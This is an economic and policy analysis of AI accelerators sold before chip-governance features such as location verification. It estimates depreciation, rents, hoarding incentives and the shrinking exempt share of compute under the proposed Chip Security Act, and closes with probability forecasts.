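The June text of the Chip Security Act excludes chips inside the United States. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the US and 10 percent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 28 percent sold outside the US amounts to about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, but some of those are Chinese-made chips that the law wouldn't cover. The country shares rely on customs records, which presumably miss many smuggled chips.

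### Which shipped chips could gain the features later

Nvidia's location check is software that uses the GPU's existing confidential computing functions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An update can add a program to a chip, but not a secret key that the factory didn't build in.

| Chips | Could an update add location checks? |
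|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and older | Probably not in a form that is hard to fake |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Possibly, but Nvidia hasn't promised it |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Yes |
| Google, Amazon and Huawei chips | Depends on each company's hardware |

Hopper is the uncertain case. It was the first Nvidia generation with confidential computing, and operators can already update the firmware of installed H100s (Dell's *PowerEdge* support page gives instructions). But the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence doesn't cover Hopper. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, Nvidia introduced the location check on Blackwell first, so a Hopper version could still follow.

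Vera Rubin chips are still rare. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

Manufacturers sold about 6.7 million H100-equivalents before 2025, about an eighth of the total expected for the end of 2026. Nearly all of them were older than Blackwell. The total pre-Blackwell stock is larger because Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips in 2025.

A100s make up much less of it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 Hopper GPUs and 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks. Because an A100 is much slower than a Hopper GPU, the A100s supply under 3 percent of the two groups' combined computing power. If Nvidia extended the check to Hopper, few of its chips would be permanently unable to run it.

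An owner whose chip can run the software may not install it. Nvidia calls its fleet software optional, although it now plans to require cloud companies outside the US to install it. A Blackwell chip without the software is therefore exempt only while the law and Nvidia's contracts let its owner decline the update.

### How an accelerator loses value

Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs or GPU memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, a rate equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year. A restart or repair fixes many of these faults, so the share of chips lost for good is lower. Even if every fault had permanently disabled a chip, about three-quarters would still work after three years. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years.

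Software support also ends, but later. Version 13 of CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs rely on, was released in August 2025 and dropped support for the V100, a data-center GPU from 2017. If Nvidia supports its later chips for as long, the A100 will lose support around 2028 and the H100 around 2030. Owners can keep using older versions of CUDA, but new AI software will gradually stop working with those versions.

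Electricity costs have little effect on how fast a chip loses value. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the data center roughly doubles that. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. Computing per watt in large AI systems has grown by a factor of 1.34 a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so a chip four years newer does the same work for about 3.5 cents. The saving is less than 8 cents an hour, while an H100 rents for almost $3 an hour.

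If a data center can't get more power, its owner may remove H100s that still run well, because a new chip could do 3.2 times as much work with the same electricity.

AI chips lose value mainly because newer ones are better. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 23 percent a year. Older chips may lose value faster than that. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Li's measure of capacity also counts memory and the connections between chips, which have evidently improved faster than raw speed.

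These rates allow a rough estimate of depreciation. Suppose a chip lasts six years, the value of its work falls 23 percent a year, and buyers discount future value at 10 percent a year. If we ignore running costs, the chip loses 27 percent of its value in the first year and 66 percent within three years.

A chip in storage loses value almost as fast as one in use, because most of the loss comes from the arrival of better chips. Even if it doesn't wear at all and still has six years of use ahead of it, it loses 23 percent of its value in the first year and 54 percent in three years. Its owner also gives up the rent it could have earned.

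### The dispute over accounting lives

A company that buys a $30,000 accelerator spreads the cost evenly over the years it expects the chip to last. If it expects six years, it deducts $5,000 a year from its profit, and if it expects three, it deducts $10,000. A longer assumed life therefore raises reported profit in the early years.

In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft depreciated their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five. The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, argued that large technology companies were inflating their earnings by assuming that AI chips would last too long. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) contrasts his argument with the rising rents of the H100, which was then about four years old.

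Both sides have some support. On a six-year schedule, a chip's book value after three years is half its purchase price, while the estimate above gives only about a third. But depreciation spreads a chip's cost over its years of use and isn't meant to show its resale price, and four-year-old H100s still earn money. The rents of 2026 reflect a shortage, though, so they are weak evidence of what an H100 would earn if new chips were plentiful.

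### Rents and resale prices

Rents for the A100 and H100 used to fall. Renting an A100 in the United States cost about $1.25 an hour in 2024. In June 2025, Amazon cut its standard hourly price by 33 percent for A100 servers and 44 percent for H100 servers.

H100 rents then began to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise, and IntuitionLabs' *Data center GPU pricing 2026*, a vendor's guide, cites a similar increase in contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026.

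The prices for the second half of 2026 come from 정's report, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a page by Spheron, which rents out GPUs.

| Date in 2026 | H100, dollars per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2.20–12.29 | Range across providers | Spheron |
| Early August | 2.69 | Index from a trading platform | 정 |
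| September 7 | 3.28 | Same index | 정 |
| Mid-October | 2.74 | Index of transactions | EconoTimes |
| October 12–18 | 3.53 | Median of 36 advertised rates | EconoTimes |

The two October figures differ by 29 percent, more than the 22 percent rise from August to September, so the apparent fall after September may not be real. Weekly rents for the H100 and H200 were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

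Evidence on purchase prices is weaker. Spheron found new H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. IntuitionLabs cites another vendor's claim that used ones sell for $6,000 to $22,000, a drop of 85 percent from the 2023 peak. That percentage fits only the bottom of the range, since a fall from $40,000 to $6,000 is 85 percent, but a fall to $22,000 is 45 percent.

The bottom of the range, $6,000, is also hard to believe for a working card in late 2026. At $2.74 an hour, a fully rented H100 brings in that much in about three months. The owner also has to pay for a server, a network and electricity, and find customers, but that could hardly explain such a low price. The figure may be out of date or describe damaged cards. At $22,000, the card would take 11 months to bring in its price, which is more plausible.

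For the A100, the clearest resale evidence is the tripling of used server prices in China by mid-2026, and export controls affected those prices.

### Why a shortage holds up old prices without a ban

New chips normally limit the price of old ones. If a new chip does three times the work of an old one, nobody who can get the new chip will pay more than a third of its price for the old one. This limit disappears when buyers can't get new chips. They then have to rent an old chip or postpone their work, and the rent for old chips rises to what the marginal user will pay.

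That happened in 2026. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. On September 7 a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour. It can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so the computing an H100 does in an hour cost about $2.93 on a B200. Renting an H100 for that hour cost 12 percent more. Some customers may have paid the higher price because their jobs were too small for a B200, but 정 reports that companies unable to get enough newer chips were turning to the H100.

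American customers paid these rents when no law restricted what they could buy, so a rise in old accelerators' prices after a cut-off date would not by itself be evidence that the law had created a scarcity premium. A shortage can also end quickly. Once factories catch up, the old limit on prices will return, and anyone who bought H100s at shortage prices will lose money however the law treats those chips.

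### How fast the pre-feature share shrinks

Suppose every accelerator sold after a certain date has governance features and no older chip receives them by update. The pre-feature share of total computing power is then:

share = s ÷ (s + n)

Here s is the fraction of the old computing power still in service, and n is the computing power sold since the cut-off date divided by all that was sold before it. If nobody has retired an old chip, s is 1. If total computing power also grows by a factor of g each year, the share after t years is 1 ÷ gᵗ.

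In the fast case, the total multiplies by 3.3 each year, the average since 2022 in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The middle case uses the more recent rate of 2.5. In the slow case, annual sales stay at their level from the year before the cut-off date, so each later year adds 60 percent of the pre-feature stock.

| Years after the cut-off | Fast | Middle | Slow |
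|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3% | 29% |

The slow case is a real possibility. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and warns that its rapid growth may not continue after 2026. Retirements matter more in this case, because fewer new chips are added. If owners retire half the old computing power within four years, the old chips' share of the total falls from 29 to 17 percent.

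Even a small share of the world's AI computing power can be a very large amount. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, it will reach about 135 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the earliest likely cut-off date for the Chip Security Act. If half of that is retired over the next three years, the remaining chips would supply only about 3 percent of the total by then, but that would still be some 67 million H100-equivalents, more than three times everything sold by the end of 2025.

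A small fraction of the stock would be enough to do something important. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One percent of the stock of 135 million would be 1.35 million, slightly more than the estimate for Anthropic's entire use at the end of 2025.

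Updates could shrink the pre-feature stock far more than an earlier cut-off date would. If every chip sold since the start of 2025 could gain the features, only the 6.7 million H100-equivalents sold before then would remain exempt, about 5 percent of the total at the end of 2027. The real number would be higher, because it would include chips from other makers that can't be updated and, unless Nvidia finds a way to update them, the Hopper chips sold in 2025. By the end of 2030, chips sold before 2025 would be at least six years old, so most would probably be out of service.

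## What the past prices predict for accelerators without governance features

In the earlier cases, a scarcity premium lasted longest where exempt units were few and buyers had no substitute. Accelerators shipped before a feature requirement would be plentiful, and their buyers could instead buy newer chips that do more work per dollar. The table compares the cases on the five quantities that set the price of a closed stock. Its last row assumes a law like the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act.

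| Good | Stock relative to demand | Rate of loss | Substitutes | Leakage of new supply | Legal risk | Price of exempt units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles | Large | Very low | Legal near-copies | Small | Ban due to expire | Jumped, then fell back |
| Large handgun magazines | Large, but short for some makes | Very low | Poor | Millions of old imports | Ban due to expire | Doubled, then fell partway |
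| Machine guns | Very small | About 0.5% a year | None close | Almost none | Moderate | High for decades |
| R-12 | About two years' use | High, through leaks | Conversion to R-134a | Heavy smuggling | Low | Doubled, then flat after inflation |
| R-22 | Larger than anyone had counted | High, through leaks | HFC blends | Recycling, and quotas until 2020 | Low for owners | Doubled, then halved |
| Ivory | Large and uncounted | Very low | Mammoth ivory | Poaching | Very high | Fell before the ban |
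| Trucks | The whole existing fleet | Moderate, through wear | New trucks | Glider kits | Low | Not measured |
| Accelerators | Very large at first | 23–30% of value a year, even in storage | Newer, faster chips | Chips whose owners disable the feature | High abroad, where resale can end the exemption | Little or no premium expected |

Accelerators are least like machine guns and most like the trucks and the banned rifles, whose buyers could get a new model that did nearly the same job.

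Whenever Nvidia releases a faster chip, all older chips lose value, even unused ones. Hoarders of R-12 didn't have this problem, because the refrigerant stayed as good as new in its cylinder and became slightly scarcer whenever some leaked from a car.

### Before the cut-off date

Huizenga's text would give Commerce 210 days from enactment to tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to require, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue them. If the bill became law in December 2026, buyers abroad would learn in the summer of 2027 which mechanisms were likely. They would then have about five months to take delivery of chips without those mechanisms.

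Most lawful buyers would have little reason to rush to buy chips without governance features. Truck fleets rushed to buy in 2006 because they expected later engines to cost thousands of dollars more and thought they might break down, whereas a location check costs a lawful buyer very little.

Buying chips early is also expensive. Suppose an idle chip loses 30 percent of its value a year and interest is 10 percent. Buying a $30,000 chip a year before it is needed then costs $12,000 in lost value and interest, or about $1,000 a month. A buyer who can use the chip immediately loses much less, so in any rush, buyers would probably order chips only a few months early and install them in data centers right away.

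Someone who stores the chip in order to resell it needs its value to rise relative to ordinary chips at this yearly rate:

(1 + interest) ÷ (1 − loss of value) − 1 = 1.10 ÷ 0.70 − 1 ≈ 57%

| Years in storage | Price the hoarder needs | Price of the same model with the feature | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,000 | $21,000 | 57% |
| 2 | $36,300 | $14,700 | 147% |
| 3 | $39,930 | $10,290 | 288% |

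If the idle chip loses only 23 percent of its value a year, the lower estimate for an unworn chip, the yearly figure falls from 57 percent to 43 percent. A 5 percent chance each year that the exemption ends and the premium disappears would instead raise the 57 percent to 60 percent.

The prices of some earlier goods rose this fast for about a year, including AR-15 rifles before the 1994 ban and R-12 in 1996. Over three years, though, the relative price has to almost quadruple, and no gun or magazine in the earlier sections came close to that. European HFC prices rose even more between 2015 and early 2018, and the price of smuggled B300 servers rose that much in about a year.

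Storing the chip is unnecessary anyway, because an owner can rent it out in the meantime without ending its exemption.

These calculations apply to buyers seeking a profit. A government or company that wants unmonitored computing for its own use might accept the loss. If it bought 100,000 chips for $3 billion and stored them for three years, it would have spent about $4 billion, including interest, on chips whose ordinary equivalents would then cost $1 billion. The $3 billion difference would in effect be the price of secrecy, which some governments could afford. Using the chips for innocent work during those three years would cost less but be easier for others to notice.

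### The first two years

Suppose 20 million exempt chips exist on the cut-off date, and buyers who object to governance features want 2 million of them. Most of the chips have to be sold to other buyers, so all 20 million sell at the ordinary price, even if the objectors would pay 50 percent more. If owners retire 20 percent of the remaining exempt chips each year, 12.8 million are left after two years, still more than six times as many as the objectors want.

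The oldest chips could even sell at a discount abroad. The June text requires a security mechanism when a chip changes hands there, and an A100 probably can't run the location check, so it would need inspections or attestations. If those cost $200 a year and a $5,000 chip has three years of use left, a buyer should offer about $500 less. Some owners might sell before the rule takes effect, as Chinese ivory shops did before their deadline.

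Smugglers are the buyers most likely to pay extra for chips without governance features. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, so a smuggled chip that stopped responding to location checks would still work. But the final rule may require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm, which would make whoever diverted the chip more likely to get caught. Suppose the checks add a 10 percent chance of losing the sale of a B300 server, which sold for $3 million in China in December. A smuggler would then pay up to $300,000 more, over half the US price, for a server without the checks.

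Whether smugglers would have to pay that premium depends on how many exempt chips they can get. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is 2 to 3 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so the existing stock could supply them for years. But few owners will sell to smugglers, and smugglers' customers want the newest models, which are the first to get the features. A premium could therefore appear on the black market while lawful buyers pay nothing extra.

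Old chips would also still face some monitoring. Stanciuc reported that Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and inspectors can count chips that have no tracking software. But Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so an owner who knew the schedule could move chips before the inspectors came.

### Later years

With 20 percent of the exempt chips retiring each year, the stock falls to 2 million after a little over ten years. The objectors' willingness to pay does not start to set the price until then.

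By that time the chips will have lost most of their value. An ordinary $30,000 chip that keeps losing 30 percent of its value a year sells for about $760 after ten years, and a 50 percent premium adds $380. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that premium is worth about $140 on the cut-off date, less than half a percent of the purchase price. This estimate is still high, because nine out of ten of the chips will have left service by then.

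The ten-year figure depends on how many exempt chips come up for sale. If the five companies that owned 71 percent of AI computing power in 2025 held the same share of the 20 million exempt chips and sold none of them, only 5.8 million would be available to others, and the shortage would come in just under five years.

They also depend on the objectors' needs staying the same. If their needs grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's total computing power has recently done, the objectors would want 12.5 million old chips after two years, about as many as would be left. But I suspect many would give up their objection before they built ever larger clusters from aging hardware and found the electricity to run them.

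### What would reverse the result

Software updates could shrink the exempt stock quickly. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the compute security expert James Petrie says that Nvidia's processors already contain the encryption key that location tracking needs. The think tank IAPS estimates that Nvidia could implement tracking in as little as six months. Someone has already demonstrated it on H100s, which makes an update for the Hopper generation more plausible. If updates reached 19 million of the 20 million chips, the objectors would be competing for the remaining million from the first day.

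More buyers would object to more intrusive features. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Owners would then have to worry about losing the use of their chips. Suppose a chip lasts six years, the value of its work falls 23 percent a year, and buyers discount future value at 10 percent. If they see a 5 percent chance each year after the first that the government will refuse to renew the license, an exempt chip is worth about 8 percent more to them than a licensed one. If they see a 20 percent chance, it is worth about a third more. If such fears led buyers to want 12 million exempt chips instead of 2 million, the shortage would come in a little over two years.

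These two changes tend to offset each other. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that manufacturers could add location checks with little delay, because advanced chips already have the necessary functions, while other mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure. Location checks would therefore leave few exempt chips and few buyers who care whether a chip is exempt. Features that limit what owners can do would probably need new hardware, so they would leave many exempt chips and many buyers who want them. Buyers would fare worst under a license requirement that most existing chips could meet through an update.

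Slower progress in chips would make hoarding pay only if something else brought the shortage forward. If idle chips lost only 10 percent of their value a year, a hoarder would need relative growth of 22 percent instead of 57. But owners would also keep old chips longer. If they retired 10 percent a year, the shortage in the example would take almost 22 years to arrive, and the discounted value of the premium would rise only from $140 to about $190.

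A computing shortage like that of 2026 would hold up the price of every old chip, with or without governance features. If chips kept their value, a reseller would need the price to rise only enough to cover the 10 percent interest. But a shortage also raises the rent a reseller gives up by storing a chip. At October's rates, a fully rented H100 could earn its used price in less than a year, so storing one would be very expensive.

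Buyers who can't switch are the remaining exception. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) reported that chip prices in China had risen dramatically and expected Chinese chips to lag for years. If Chinese chips become good enough, they will limit what anyone in China pays for an unmonitored Nvidia chip, much as legal near-copies limited the price of banned rifles.

### Do old chips fade away or remain a gap?

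Writers on chip governance agree that millions of chips without the features would stay in use for years, but they disagree about how much this matters.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls the existing stock of chips without governance features "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". It argues that rules need to cover new computing power as it enters the market, not all computing power at once, and that the ungoverned share will shrink as new chips spread. It cites as precedents the phaseouts of CFCs and leaded gasoline, which both allowed years for transition.

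Demand for R-12 fell as old cars were scrapped, which supports him on the direction of change. Accelerators without governance features should decline faster, to about 6 percent of total computing power within three years if recent growth rates continue.

But each pound of CFC destroys some ozone, so halving emissions roughly halves the damage, whereas one cluster of old AI chips might be enough for a dangerous project, however small its share of the world's total. Gomes himself cites research in which ten training examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing removed a model's safeguards. Old chips could do that for as long as they work.

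Several other works treat the existing stock of chips as a serious gap. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove what a chip had done or block forbidden uses. They list stockpiles of legal chips without the processor among the main threats to their scheme, since someone could use them to train prohibited models. They would start with a census of existing chips, using manufacturers' records, then register the chips, inspect a random selection, and recall and retrofit as many as they could. They expect very high coverage because a few large companies hold most of the chips.

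A census of accelerators could miss important stocks, as EPA's count did in the R-22 phaseout. That count left out wholesalers, contractors and building owners, whose stocks apparently helped turn the expected shortage into a glut. Accelerators would be easier to count because each has a known maker and most sit in large data centers, so the gaps would be among small holders.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives old chips no exemption. Countries that joined would require owners to report every cluster larger than 16 H100s and would either monitor the chips where they are or move them to monitored sites. According to the proposal, data centers with 100,000 chips should be easy to find, it is unclear whether those with 1,000 would be, and clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

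A rule like that would affect prices the way the ivory bans did. Owners who expected it would have a reason to hide their chips or sell them to someone outside the agreement. But most AI chips could still do permitted work, so their legal price would be less likely to collapse than the price of tusks.

Chip owners would resist retrofitting, as California's car owners did in the 1960s. Most AI chips belong to far fewer owners, who are much easier to find but have more lobbyists.

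Other writers worry about delay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls development time an unresolved constraint, because new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace older accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that research should therefore start before governments know exactly which features they want. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, adds that replacing or retrofitting old chips gets harder as factories make more of them.

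The arithmetic supports both sides. At recent growth rates, delaying the cut-off date by a year makes the exempt stock 2.5 times as large, but its share of the total still shrinks just as quickly after the cut-off.

Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power a dangerous project needs. Aarne and Petrie think a small remainder is tolerable. They would probably exempt gaming cards, and they admit that recalling those already sold would be impractical. In their view, whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use that lead to build defenses. But they can't rule out that even small amounts could be dangerous, in which case they would rely on police and intelligence agencies.

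This view may not hold as algorithms improve, because better algorithms let an old chip do more, as new accessories did for old submachine guns. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances also help the leaders. That is a good argument about who wins a race, but it is less convincing for a weapon that needs only a fixed amount of computing.

A glut of old accelerators would keep the scarcity premium near zero, but it would also let people buy unmonitored chips cheaply, so low prices wouldn't prove the optimists right. Large magazines doubled in price after the 1994 ban without becoming rarer in crime, and old accelerators might not get more expensive at all.

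### Forecasts

The probabilities below are this report's own rough judgements. The middle column assumes that Congress passes something close to the June text and that Commerce puts it into effect by the end of 2028. The last column assumes a stricter law that requires a license to operate new chips but lets owners use and resell old ones without one. "Premium" means the extra price of an exempt chip over the same model with the feature, in the same country and week. This comparison removes most of the effect of export bans and general shortages.

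| Outcome | Location checks | Operating licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales outside the US run at least 15% above trend for the two quarters before the cut-off date, then drop below it | 20% | 70% |
| Lawful buyers pay a premium of at least 10% at some point in the first two years | 5% | 45% |
| Chips that can't run the check sell for at least 5% less in lawful trade abroad | 35% | 10% |
| Black-market buyers in China pay a premium of at least 10% in the first two years | 40% | 60% |
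| Lawful buyers pay a premium of at least 25% five years after the cut-off date | 5% | 20% |
| Resellers store more than 100,000 chips, unused, to profit from the exemption | 2% | 7% |

The figures for China are the least certain. Dealers there might charge more for untraceable chips, or customers might disconnect the new ones and not care whether a chip is traceable.

Used-server listings would give the earliest evidence of a premium. If sellers start to advertise the firmware version or the date of manufacture, some buyers care about the exemption. If lawful buyers in Europe paid 10 percent more for untracked H200s within six months of a location-check rule, the estimate of 2 million objectors would be far too low, or the stock for sale would be much smaller than it looks. If the listings show no price difference between tracked and untracked chips after two years, there would be little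 reason to expect a premium under location checks.

Nvidia's sales are growing quickly anyway, so detecting early buying would require comparing sales across regions. A surge abroad without a similar one in the United States, which the June text exempts, would be fairly good evidence of early buying. Hoarding should widen the gap between the number of chips delivered and the number running. Normal installation delays already make that gap large, so only a large increase would be evidence of hoarding.

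Two official decisions could change the odds before prices move. Commerce's report on the mechanisms would show whether the department wants software, inspections or something more intrusive. Huizenga's text also lets Commerce waive the requirements, with at least 30 days' notice to Congress, if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, harm national security and leave too many foreign chips outside the rules. Anyone who had paid extra for an exempt chip would then struggle to recover the premium from a buyer who knew about the notice.
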